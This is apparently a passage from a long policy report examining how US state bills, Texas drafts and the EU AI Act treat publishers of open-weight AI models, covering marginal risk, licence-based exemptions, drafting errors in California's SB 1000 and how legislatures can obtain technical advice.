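On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies argued for open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models. The letter was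 therefore mainly a response to possible federal restrictions, which could do far more to stop open releases than a state reporting duty would.

The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Because many companies can offer the same model, they have to compete on price and service. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* adds that open models remain important for sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised cybersecurity testing. A hospital, for example, could use one to summarise patient records without sending them to an outside company.

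Outside researchers also benefit, because they can examine a model's behaviour, look for weaknesses and test new safeguards without asking the developer for access. The letter argues that openness could therefore make AI safer, and that relying on a few closed models would leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

These are good reasons to keep open releases lawful and affordable, but they don't justify exempting publishers from every duty. The hospital would lose its private model if a bill made publishers keep their weights secret or required every copy to report back to them, but it would lose nothing if the publisher had to test the model before release. The letter asks legislators to avoid "premature restrictions" and praises rigorous evaluation. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software, and their sales may grow when more organisations run their own models.

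A separate argument for exemption is that publishers cannot comply with duties that require control over a model after release. This argument applies even to a model with few benefits, but it does not justify exempting publishers from testing or documentation. Slater concludes that openness alone should not exempt anyone from regulation.

### The case against an exemption

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Nobody can recall weights once they are released, and removing a large model's refusals could cost as little as the $17 calculated earlier.

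Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that open models may pose a higher risk of misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed ones, but he opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and a complete exemption for less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

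Anthropic sells access to closed models, so rules that slow its open competitors could help the company. But the testing proposal would also bind Anthropic. It would exempt the volunteer and the university based on their models' capabilities, so a legislature that adopted it would not need to define "open".

A full exemption could also reward companies for labeling their models open. Suppose release D's developer and a competitor have equally capable models, but the competitor keeps its weights private. If SB 53 exempted open releases, only the competitor would be subject to the duties and penalties for large frontier developers, even though mistakes in release D would be harder to correct. A company might also publish one small model and claim that this made its whole business exempt.

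### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose 1,000 attackers try to break into hospital networks each year and 20 succeed. A company then builds a new model. If it offers the model only as an online service, 22 succeed, because the service's filters miss some requests. If it publishes the weights, 26 succeed.

The marginal risk of the open release is six additional break-ins, four of which result from publishing the weights instead of offering the model as a service. The other 20 would have happened anyway, so they are no reason to restrict the model. If hospitals also used the open model to find and repair their own weaknesses, successful break-ins might fall to 18, fewer than the 20 expected without the release, and the release would have made hospitals safer overall.

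The letter and Amodei disagree about this last effect. The letter says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open weights spread this ability widely. Amodei replies that broad access could just as easily favour attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Both arguments are plausible for their own examples, which suggests that a statute should distinguish between kinds of harm. Neither document measures how much open models help either side.

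In a July 2024 report on open models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, considered marginal risk, meaning the risk added by open access. Meyer and Tsang explain in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* that the agency weighed this risk against the benefits of open models. It recommended collecting more evidence before imposing restrictions, but left open the possibility of restricting some models later. Supporters of open weights can still cite the agency's method, but its conclusion is now old. As of April 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 5×10^25 operations, and open models have become much more capable since.

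An estimate of the risk a release adds depends on the baseline as much as the method. Once anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model, an American company that publishes an equally capable model adds little risk. A state that drives that company away from open release may only send its users to Kimi K3. But every developer can make the same argument by comparing its model with the one released before it. If ten successive releases each add four break-ins, together they add 40, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

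A bill can prevent this by setting a fixed baseline. SB 53 partly does so, because its exclusion for publicly accessible information does not apply when the only other sources are foundation models. However, this stricter baseline may count a danger that stopping one more release would not reduce.

### Recent evidence on open models

The evidence of harm is clearest for sexual images, including synthetic child abuse material and images made with nudification apps. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) cites a court complaint's allegation that people visited nudification sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024. That figure counts visits, so it doesn't show how many of the images came from open models. But convincing fakes once took skill and effort, so open tools that are cheap and easy to use have added a substantial marginal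 risk.

The evidence that open models could cause catastrophic harm comes more from what they can do than from incidents. Axios reports that Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models. If a closed frontier model would give dangerous help without its safeguards, an open model of similar ability may do so too, and its publisher can't stop users from removing the safeguards. Better training methods might reduce this risk. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising approach, but a drafter shouldn't assume such methods already work well enough to justify an exemption.

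A large developer can measure marginal risk more directly before release. It can give one group of testers the model with its refusals removed, give another group only existing tools, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless version of a dangerous task. A state could require such a trial for the most capable models. The volunteer couldn't afford one, and the state has little reason to require it for her drawing model.

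This evidence supports banning tools made for sexual abuse, whatever their licence, and requiring tests of highly capable models before release. It gives little support for heavy duties on every open model, most of which can do far less than Kimi K3.

### The conditional exemption in Texas's drafts

In 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione drafted a Texas bill, known as TRAIGA, on AI systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The bill called these systems high-risk. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* exempted a developer who released a system under a free and open-source licence if it met three conditions:

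- The system "is not deployed as a high-risk artificial intelligence system".
- The developer has taken "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody can use it as one without substantial modifications.
- The weights and technical architecture are public.

The university behind release B could easily publish its text model's weights and architecture. But suppose a landlord in Houston pastes rental applications into the model, asks for a ranking and relies mainly on the answer. He has put the unmodified model to a high-risk use. The draft didn't specify whose deployment counted, so read literally, it could let a stranger's decision end the university's exemption after release.

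The university would also struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps, because a model that can answer general questions can also rank tenants. Dean Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the draft never defined the required steps and that he doubted any open-weight model would be exempt in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* similarly called the exemption weak, "bordering on nonsensical".

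The obvious step for the university would be to add a licence term forbidding use in housing decisions. Doing so could lose it the exemption, because Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as filed in House Bill 1709, defined an open-source system as one that people could use or modify "for any purpose" without permission. The university could also lose the exemption by leaving the term out.

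The filed bill also required enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system using the code, the weights, and the same or similar data. The university could supply this if it had kept good records, but the volunteer couldn't, because she doesn't know what data her starting model was trained on.

Without the exemption, a developer with reason to believe its system broke the rules would have had to correct it, including by withdrawing, disabling or recalling it as appropriate. The university could have corrected its own copy but not the landlord's. After a notice from the Attorney General, the university would have had 30 days to cure a violation or face a fine. The filed bill set that fine at $50,000 to $100,000, up from $5,000 to $10,000 in the first draft.

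Both versions exempted small businesses as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. That definition covers for-profit businesses, so a small charity that did business in Texas might not have qualified. A bill meant to protect small non-profits and volunteers should name them in the exemption.

In another respect, the exemption was too broad. The drafts prohibited anyone from developing a system that could produce illegal sexual deepfakes, but they also excluded such systems from the "high-risk" category. The publisher of an open nudification model could therefore meet the exemption's conditions and escape the prohibition, although criminal law would still apply. This was almost certainly an accident, and the drafters could have avoided it by exempting open developers only from the sections on high-risk systems.

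Capriglione abandoned this approach. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* reports that he refiled the bill in March 2025 without provisions on high-risk systems. According to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, the version Governor Greg Abbott signed that June prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, impair constitutional rights or incite crimes. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* notes that "developer" includes someone whose system is "given" to people in Texas, so people who release models for free can qualify. Honest publishers need an exemption much less when a law prohibits intentional wrongdoing, because a stranger's misuse does not show what the publisher intended.

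### The licence test in California's age-signal law

California has enacted an exemption for open-source operating systems, a useful comparison from ordinary software. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, operating systems must signal users' ages to applications starting January 1, 2027. Without the exemption, the penalties could have ruined a volunteer project. At up to $2,500 per affected child, a negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost $2.5 million.

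Legislators amended the Act through AB 1856, which passed its final votes 39–0 in the Senate and 69–0 in the Assembly, according to CyberInsider. The governor approved the bill on September 10, 2026, and it became Chapter 184 of that year's statutes, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026).

The text published by CalMatters (2026) contains two changes that help open projects. The duty to collect ages now applies only if an operating system "has an account setup feature". The definition of an operating system provider also now excludes anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under terms that let a recipient "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". EFF still objects to age-gating, but it dropped its opposition after legislators exempted open-source systems and abandoned a plan to extend the law to browsers and websites.

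The change about account set-up is the better drafting because it applies the duty only to systems with the feature that the duty depends on. It would protect a simple proprietary system without accounts as well as a version of Linux. The licence test protects even open systems that have accounts, including those from large companies that could easily ask users their age.

Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the exclusion covers any entity that distributes a qualifying operating system or application. Microsoft and Google both distribute open-source applications, so either could argue that it is not an operating system provider, even for its proprietary systems. No court has ruled on this, and a judge might well reject a reading that defeated most of the Act. The legislature could have removed the doubt by excluding a person only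 "with respect to an operating system" distributed under qualifying terms. Systems that mix open and proprietary parts would still be difficult; CyberInsider's example is Valve's SteamOS.

The words "or application" do little to help developers of open-source apps. A volunteer who offers an open-source photo editor through an app store is a "developer" under the Act, a separate role with its own duty to request an age signal. If her users run an exempt version of Linux, nobody has to supply the signal she must request. An AI bill can create the same problem if it exempts a model's publisher but requires deployers to obtain documents from that publisher. The Texas drafts avoided this by requiring deployers to assess their systems only with information that they reasonably knew or could obtain.

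The Colorado General Assembly passed a similar law, *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026), which applies to operating system providers that run an app store commercially or offer one preinstalled. BillTrack50 lists certain open-source software among the bill's exclusions, and Slater describes the approach as similar to California's. The link to a commercial app store is a useful addition, because a company with such a store usually has the accounts and staff that the duty requires.

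### Applying licence tests to AI models

A state might copy California's phrase into an AI bill and exempt anyone who distributes a *model* under terms that let a recipient copy, redistribute and modify it. This would work well for models under the Apache licence, but less well for the many other open-weight models whose licences treat some uses or recipients differently.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets most people copy, change and share the model, but it forbids a list of harmful uses. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for separate permission. California's phrase refers to "a recipient", not every recipient, and does not mention use. Meta could therefore argue that it qualifies, while an opponent could reply that the largest companies have no permission to copy the model. A court would have to settle this dispute, even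 though the answer has no bearing on how much control Meta has over the copies.

The table compares California's wording with the Texas definition and the test in the EU's AI Act, assuming the publisher has put the weights online for anyone to download.

| Licence | California's age-signal wording | Texas House Bill 1709 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, with no information about training data | Qualifies | Fails | Can qualify |
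| Llama 3.1 licence | Arguable | Fails | Probably fails |
| Non-commercial use only | Arguable | Fails | Fails |
| No licence file at all | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |

Publishers have equally little control over downloaded copies in all four rows, but those who forget to add a licence file, an easy mistake for hobbyists, are the least likely to be exempt.

Licence tests can also exempt too much. A company could sell a model privately to 30 businesses, without publishing the weights, under terms that allowed copying, redistribution and modification. It would know every customer and could contact each one about a problem, but California's wording would exempt it.

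If a bill uses a licence test to subsidise or protect freely reusable work, it should state whether a licence that bans dangerous uses still qualifies. Otherwise, a publisher might remove a sensible restriction to keep its exemption.

### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act gives open models lighter duties instead of a full exemption. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* quotes the main conditions. The licence must grant all four rights of access, use, modification and distribution, and the model's weights, architecture and usage information must be public. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the provider must not monetise the model.

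A provider that qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. This division makes sense because publishing the weights and architecture gives other companies much of what they need to know about a model but doesn't reveal its training data.

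Relief ends above 10^25 training operations, where the Act presumes systemic risk. The European Commission confirms that the additional duties for such models apply to open ones too. The effect on the examples used for thresholds would be as follows:

- The university's release B took 8.4×10^22 operations. This is slightly below the 10^23 that the Commission's guidelines use as an indication of a general-purpose model, so the university probably needs no exemption.
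- A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that took 3×10^24 operations could qualify if its licence and other terms met the conditions.
- Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 operations. It would have the duties for systemic risk under any licence.

An efficient but very capable model could therefore keep the relief. The Act partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate other models as having systemic risk. A state without a specialist agency could use the staged test described earlier.

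A state should be more careful about copying the monetisation condition, since a developer's revenue is a better guide to what it can afford. If the state keeps the condition, it should specify whether a donation button on the volunteer's page counts as monetisation, and whether a company loses the exemption by selling an online service based on the same model.

### Exempting an act instead of a company

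For most AI safety bills, a general exemption for open releases is the wrong tool. A threshold can exclude small models, and duties can depend on what a person knows and controls. A narrow exemption is still useful where a legislature has inherited a broad duty that it can't rewrite in time. It could be worded like this:

> A person who makes a model's weights available for anyone to download has no duty under this chapter to monitor, disable or recall a copy that another person runs. This section does not affect any duty that applies before release, any duty to report an incident the person has discovered, or any duty for a copy the person runs.

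This clause would relieve the volunteer even if she had forgotten to add a licence. The company behind release D would not have to switch off strangers' copies, but it would still have to test the model, report incidents it discovered and keep its own chatbot within the law. The clause would treat Meta the same way for Llama as for a model under the Apache licence.

The bill should also define when a release counts as open. A company that offers a model as an online service in January and publishes the weights in June should have the ordinary duties for those five months. If it publishes only a smaller version of the model, the relief should apply only to that version. If people must apply for access, the release should count as open only when approval is automatic, because a company that chooses its recipients knows who they are and can contact them.

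## Bringing technical and legal knowledge into the drafting

Many of the faults described so far are easy for someone with the relevant expertise to spot. A lawyer who works with open-source licences would notice at once that a publisher cannot revoke the Apache licence, and anyone who has fine-tuned an image model knows that one person can do it at home. The difficulty is getting such people to read the bill while its text can still change.

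### Where someone can catch an error

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsor is an outside group that proposed it and often helped write it. Lawyers at the Office of Legislative Counsel turn the author's idea into statutory language. They know how a new section fits into the existing code, but few have reason to know how people publish models.

A policy committee hears the bill next. A committee staff member, called a consultant, writes an analysis that explains the bill and lists the groups for and against it. This is usually the best time for an outsider to correct a technical mistake, because the consultant has to understand the subject and the author can still amend the text easily.

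An appropriations committee then considers the cost to the state. The Senate Committee on Appropriations warned that SB 1000 might bring more cases to the courts because it would cover more providers. The Assembly's appropriations committee expected minor costs for the Department of Justice. Neither committee was responsible for assessing the bill's burden on volunteers.

After committees in both houses have finished with a bill, members can still amend it on the floor, often without another hearing. California's constitution requires the final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote. That is enough time to find a broken cross-reference, but not to gather opinions from volunteers in several countries.

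The governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot change its wording. Micheli (2025), in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, explains that a governor may attach a signing message, which can ask for follow-up legislation. These messages are not binding, but agencies and the legislature generally follow them. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), when Newsom signed AB 715, an education bill, he welcomed its authors' commitment to a follow-up measure on concerns about unintended consequences. An open-source group that has lost in the legislature can ask for a similar promise, though it will be subject to the faulty law in the meantime.

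New York's governor has more influence over wording, because she can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. The RAISE Act lost its distillation clause this way, nine months after both houses passed the bill. But the governor's staff and legislative leaders negotiate such changes largely in private, so an expert whom neither side consults may not see the new text until it is settled.

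### SB 1000 from introduction to signature

SB 1000 had no outside sponsor. It came from Senator Becker, after what the Senate's analysts called many conversations with stakeholders. Only two legislators voted against the bill itself.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Becker introduces the bill, which already removes the million-user minimum |
| April 13 | The Senate privacy committee approves it, 8–1 |
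| May 19 | The Senate passes it, 33–1 |
| June 9 | Becker rewrites the licence clause |
| June 16 | The Assembly privacy committee approves it, 15–0, with no opposition on file |
| June 23 | GitHub publicises the open-source coalition's objection |
| July 3 | The Software Freedom Conservancy replies |
| August 17 | WITNESS asks the legislature to keep the licence clause |
| August 21 | Legislators replace the licence clause on the Assembly floor |
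| August 25 and 27 | The Assembly passes the bill, 72–0, and the Senate agrees to the changes, 40–0 |
| September 30 | The governor signs it, and it takes effect |

In its June analysis, the Assembly's privacy committee described the rewritten licence clause as compatible with common licensing practices. A week later, GitHub explained that the clause was not compatible. The committee had recognised that licences were a problem, but its solution still relied on a power to terminate that standard open licences don't give.

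The same analysis quotes an earlier warning from TechNet, a technology industry group, that the bill left model developers to police their licensees. TechNet supported the bill on the condition that it be amended, so its warning did not count as opposition.

The coalition's objection, which asked for targeted changes, was not recorded as opposition either. On August 25, two months after GitHub's post, the Senate's floor analysis still listed no opposition, and CalMatters' list of positions also omits the four companies. Someone in another state who reads only the official analyses could conclude that nobody in the open-source world had objected to the licence clause. Comparing successive versions of the bill gives a better picture, because the August rewrite shows that someone's complaint had succeeded.

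The wider scope was deliberate and stayed in every version of the bill. In April, the Senate privacy committee explained that removing the user minimum would extend the labelling duties to "those who download and modify open-source systems". This weakens the argument that the volunteer behind release A only modified an image model rather than "produced" one, because courts may consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear. Becker also discussed the change at a news conference in August, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. The Assembly committee listed the change once among "various minor adjustments" and later among the bill's major changes.

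Becker's reason was that current labelling standards cost little to implement compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that spends $50 million on training, but the volunteer may have spent $50, and a weekend of adding labels would take her more effort than making the model did. Anyone who has published a fine-tuned model could have pointed this out. The legislature might still have covered her, but it would have had a reason to give her fewer duties or a smaller penalty.

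Disability Rights California, a group with no special knowledge of AI, corrected a different mistake. The February version exempted accessibility products, but Becker dropped that exemption in March. The group then explained that people with conditions such as cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech. A label could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability.

Becker feared that bad actors would abuse an exemption, so he proposed that labels state whether a system was assistive technology. Such a label would have suggested that the speaker was disabled. In August, legislators exempted assistive systems until 2029. The statement about assistive technology becomes part of the label the day the exemption ends, so the objection will probably return.

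Floor amendments can also bring more people under a bill. In June, the Assembly committee reported that Becker had agreed not to change the Act's exemption for films, television, streaming and video games. The August text exempted only video games, as Morrison Foerster notes, and the Assembly voted four days later without another committee hearing.

Legislators had meant SB 1000 to correct the AI Transparency Act before the act took effect. Because they missed that date, large providers were subject to the old revocation rule for eight weeks.

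### Drafting faults and the enacted text

Before the August amendments, SB 1000 also contained several faults of plain drafting. The table checks them against the text that became law.

| Fault in the bill in mid-August | In the enacted text? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The power to seek court orders against licensees refers to subdivision (c), but the bill has moved the rule to (b) | No; legislators deleted the power | The Act no longer has a special provision for such orders |
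| The bill deletes the definition of "latent" but still requires a "latent disclosure" | Yes | Small; a court would use the word's ordinary meaning |
| The "disclosure verification tool" is twice called an "AI disclosure verification tool" | Yes | Probably none |
| The list of minor changes that need no label omits "resampling", which an earlier version included | Yes | An AI tool that only changes an audio file's sampling rate may have to add a label |
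| The definition of a hosting platform lacks the word "of" | Yes | The sentence is hard to read, though its aim is fairly clear |

Leaving out resampling may have been deliberate, but the broken cross-reference was plainly a mistake. The error was in the bill Becker introduced and stayed there for 193 days, through four committees and a Senate vote. Finding it takes no knowledge of AI. A simple program could list every cross-reference and defined term in a bill, and a clerk could check the list after each amendment.

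Because of the August amendments, the Act will still ban falsely calling a system assistive technology from January 1, 2029, but no civil penalty will apply. The $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming the assistive-technology exemption expires on that date, and the Act's ordinary penalty section, which has no end date, excludes these false claims. That is also when labels must begin to state whether a system is assistive, though the drafters may have reasoned that there would be no exemption left to abuse.

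WITNESS found a technical gap in the Act, which does not address what should happen when an AI tool crops a picture and breaks its existing label. WITNESS proposed that the tool create an updated label linked to the original, as far as technically feasible. It had reviewed labels on major platforms and found that such breaks were among the most common ways information about a picture's origin was lost.

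Legislators did not adopt the proposal. WITNESS sent it in a letter on August 17, four days before the final amendments, leaving little time to work out what it would require of small publishers. Someone would have had to add another feature to open image software. If WITNESS had sent the same letter in March, it could have led to a proper discussion.

### Expert advice before the drafting of SB 53

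Much of the expert work on SB 53 came before the main drafting. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom turned to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released its final report that June. It took no position on any bill. Senator Wiener then based the transparency parts of SB 53 on the group's ideas.

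On scope, the group considered training compute the most attractive measure of a model's cost, but advised combining it with other measures. SB 53 partly follows this advice by adding a revenue test for the heavier duties. The group was wary of thresholds based only on a developer's size, and SB 53 has none, because revenue matters only once a developer has a frontier model. SB 53 also has no thresholds based on a model's test results or its effects in use, which the group found promising but acknowledged had practical problems.

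The group also advised that thresholds should be able to change as the technology does. SB 53 provides for this by requiring the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) describes the resulting recommendations as based on technological developments, international standards and input from many stakeholders. The department must consider input from the open-source community, academics, industry and government bodies.

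This gives open publishers a regular chance to be heard, rather than only when someone introduces a bill. But the department is required to make recommendations only about who is covered, not about what covered developers must do. It does not have to consider, for example, at what point a publisher "discovers" an incident involving a copy it does not run. The legislature can also ignore the recommendations.

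The AI Transparency Act has no such review, although it covers far more volunteers and depends on labelling methods that are still developing. A state copying either law could require a yearly review of both definitions and duties, and have the reviewing agency publish its answers to comments.

Politics as well as expert advice shaped SB 53. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The late increase in the revenue threshold, for example, was not based on the working group's research. The group had also recommended independent assessment of companies' safety claims, but SB 53 only requires large developers to describe the part outside evaluators played. Illinois later required yearly audits.

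Still, the early report gave both sides a common starting point. The group stressed transparency, and publishers of open weights can meet most transparency duties before release. SB 1000's licence clause had no comparable preparation, and legislators were still replacing it ten days before the end of the session.

### Is there a capacity gap?

Slater argues that the recent California debates expose a "capacity gap". He thinks workable solutions exist, but reaching them takes people with technical and legal expertise who can take part in the legislative process. The age-signal law supports his argument, since legislators exempted open-source operating systems only after developers and users had explained the problem.

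SB 1000 partly supports him. California has a full-time legislature with one of the largest staffs in the country, yet its committee misjudged how open licences work. One consultant prepared the eleven-page June analysis, which covers sexual deepfakes, fraud, elections, watermarking and software licensing, and nobody can be an expert in all of these.

Most states also have less time. Colorado's regular session lasts 120 days, Utah's lasts 45, and Texas's lasts 140 days every second year. GitHub publicised the coalition's objection 134 days after Becker introduced SB 1000. Even if a bill were introduced on the first day of the session, an objection that took as long would come two weeks after Colorado's session ended and only six days before Texas's did. The corrected licence clause took 193 days, which is longer than any of these sessions.

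Legislators with little time often copy another state's law, including its mistakes. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told California senators in April that Washington State had adopted HB 1170, which mirrors California's AI Transparency Act, including its requirement for visible labels. California dropped that requirement five months later. A drafter who borrows from a recent statute should check whether the state that passed it is amending it.

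But a lack of expertise does not explain the removal of the user minimum. The Senate committee knew that the change would reach people who modify open models, and Morgan Lewis had pointed out the wider scope before the bill passed. GitHub's post described the coalition's concern as "a narrow but important problem" and mentioned neither the minimum nor the hosting duty, although the hosting duty will apply to both GitHub and Hugging Face.

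None of the organisations on CalMatters' list of positions represents hobbyists or university laboratories. The experts who took part fixed the clause that worried their own employers or members, but nobody represented the volunteer behind release A. A committee could hire more engineers and still overlook her unless someone asked the engineers to consider publishers of her size.

Open-source groups also tend to comment on bills late. Mozilla (2024) and its co-signatories published their letter on SB 1047 in August, six months after the bill was introduced. They thanked Senator Wiener's team for its willingness to engage with outsiders, so the team might well have considered an earlier letter. Small organisations can't follow every bill in fifty states, so a bill's author has good reason to contact them first.

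### Who supplies the advice, and who pays for it

Companies know their own systems best and can pay people to follow a bill from start to finish, but they also have the most money at stake. In a letter on SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that managing investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, gave it "keen insight" into the technology. That is probably true, but those investments also gave the firm a reason to oppose anything that would raise the companies' costs. The firm disclosed the investments, so the senator could see that interest.

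Advocacy groups often help write the bills they support. In a statement released by Senator Josh Becker's office, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition described supporting legislators "in crafting and passing" the AI Transparency Act. The group's letter supporting SB 1000 opens with the same sentence as Becker's own statement. Shared wording is common in legislatures and doesn't show who wrote it first, but a legislator who reads both documents is getting the same argument from each.

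Knowing a subject well does not make someone a good drafter. The Transparency Coalition helped draft the Act that contained the 96-hour revocation rule. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored SB 1047. That bill at one stage compared every future model with one from 2024, and its final text seems to have left cheap fine-tunes in no category. These groups understood deepfakes and catastrophic risk, but their bills still needed review by people who understood licences, fine-tuning and statutory definitions.

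Practitioners can supply facts that neither engineers nor lawyers are likely to know. ForensicVB, a forensics company, supported dropping the visible labels because of reports that offenders mark real images of child abuse as AI-generated, hoping that investigators will look elsewhere. Its letter gave no figures on how often this happens, but it described a way labels can cause harm that a committee might not have thought of.

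Academics are usually paid by a university and can spend months on a question, as the governor's working group did. They may still have research grants from AI companies, which a committee should ask about. The California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit, also places scientists and engineers in state government for a year at a time. These fellows can tell a busy consultant whether a technical letter makes sense.

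Charities can speak for people who have no lobbyist. EFF (2026) did this for independent developers when it objected to AB 412's exemptions. The Software Freedom Conservancy offered senators help from its licensing staff. Both groups rely largely on donations, so they don't need to sell a product, but their causes and supporters can also influence their advice.

The argument over SB 1000's licence clause shows how hard it is to judge advice by the adviser's motive. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells AI products, so Kühn had reason to suspect the companies of using open source as a pretext to escape the Act. But in its post, GitHub asked for relief only from the licensing rule, not from the labels or the verification tool, which cost more to provide. Companies that wanted to escape the Act would probably have asked for more.

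Kühn also has an interest, because the Conservancy campaigns for developers to leave GitHub and his article presents the dispute as another reason to do so. Neither side's motives affect whether a publisher can revoke the Apache licence, and a committee consultant can check that by reading a few paragraphs of the licence. When advisers disagree about a document or a calculation, checking it is quicker than deciding whom to trust.

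A committee should also notice when an adviser is repeating someone else's view. WITNESS specialises in video evidence, so its agreement with the Conservancy added little to the case on licensing. Its proposal about cropped pictures rested on its own research, so it deserved more attention.

Volunteers give advice on bills in their evenings and weekends. The Conservancy tried to make this easier with a template letter that supporters could put into their own words. Template letters show a legislator that people care, but fifty similar letters repeat the same argument. Three paragraphs from a hobbyist about what the bill would require her to do to publish her model would be more useful. A state could pay a small fee for such accounts, which would cost far less than a lawsuit over an unclear clause.

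### A review list for drafters

Drafters get more specific answers when they send each reader one clause and one example release, and ask them to write down every step they would take to comply, than when they ask general questions such as "Is this bill good for open source?" If a reader gets stuck at a step, the drafter knows which words to change. Where money is at stake, it helps to have two readers with opposing interests each propose replacement wording.

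| Clause | Whom to ask | Question | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | An engineer who has trained large models, and a university laboratory | Can you tell before training whether the bill covers you? | Before introduction |
| Definition of developer | A volunteer fine-tuner, and the maintainer of a project with many contributors | Does this include you, and could you tell without a lawyer? | Before introduction, and after any change to the definition |
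| Duties after release | A publisher of open weights | Could you do this for a copy you do not run? | Before the first policy hearing |
| Licence terms | One licensing lawyer from a company and one from a charity | Can someone using the Apache, MIT or GPL licence unchanged comply? | Before the first policy hearing |
| Labelling | A researcher who tests whether labels survive, and a group that relies on them | What removes the label, and what should happen then? | Before the first policy hearing |
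| Hosting | The staff of a large hub, and whoever runs a university's download server | How would you find out that a model breaks the rule? | Before the first policy hearing |
| Penalties | The attorney general's office, and a volunteer | What would an honest mistake lasting 30 days cost? | Before the appropriations hearing |
| Cross-references and defined terms | Legislative counsel, and one careful reader new to the bill | Does every reference lead to the right rule? | After every amendment, above all on the floor |
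| Review clause | The agency that will carry out the review | What information will you need, and from whom? | Before the final vote |

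## Checking what the laws have done to open releases

The burdens described so far are mostly inferred from the text of the statutes. There has been little time to find out whether the laws have kept anyone from publishing a model. By December 5, 2026, SB 53 and AB 2013 had been in force for eleven months and SB 1000 for 66 days. The hosting duty and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

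### Signs of a burden

A law that burdens open releases could change what publishers do in several ways, and each has other possible causes.

| Sign | How to look for it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withholds or delays a model | Compare announced and actual release dates, and ask the developer | Poor test results or a change of business plan |
| A publisher blocks a state | Try the same download from California and from Nevada | Another California law |
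| A publisher changes its licence | Compare the old and new licence files | A wish to charge large customers |
| A download disappears | Compare saved copies of a hub's listings | A copyright complaint or a newer version |
| A publisher spends time or money on compliance | Ask publishers to keep records | Work they would have done anyway |
| The state brings a case | Search court records and official announcements | Conduct that other laws also forbid |

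A changed licence is easy to verify because the old and new versions are usually public. A withheld model is much harder to detect, because a company that decides against a release has no reason to announce it, and a volunteer who reads the law and gives up leaves no record.

Comparing models that a law covers with models it doesn't can help show the law's effect. SB 1000's labelling duty covers image models but not text models, while AB 2013 covers both. Suppose a hub received 1,000 new image models and 3,000 new text models in September, then 900 and 3,150 in October. Text uploads grew by 5 percent. If image uploads had grown at the same rate, the hub would have received 1,050, or 150 more than it did. SB 1000 might have caused the shortfall, or a popular new text model might have drawn hobbyists away from images. Several months of figures would make the comparison more reliable.

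The hosting duty is a better test because its start date is known. A university or a legislative committee could save a list of the image models on the main hubs in December and check it again in February. They would need to save the list before January 1, because it would be hard to reconstruct once pages are gone.

### Why predictions are weak evidence

*How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), from Engine, a non-profit that lobbies for startups, argues that New York's RAISE Act would make developers restrict the availability of their models because they would not want to be held responsible for other people's actions. Engine also expected SB 53 to add cost and uncertainty, though less than SB 1047 would have.

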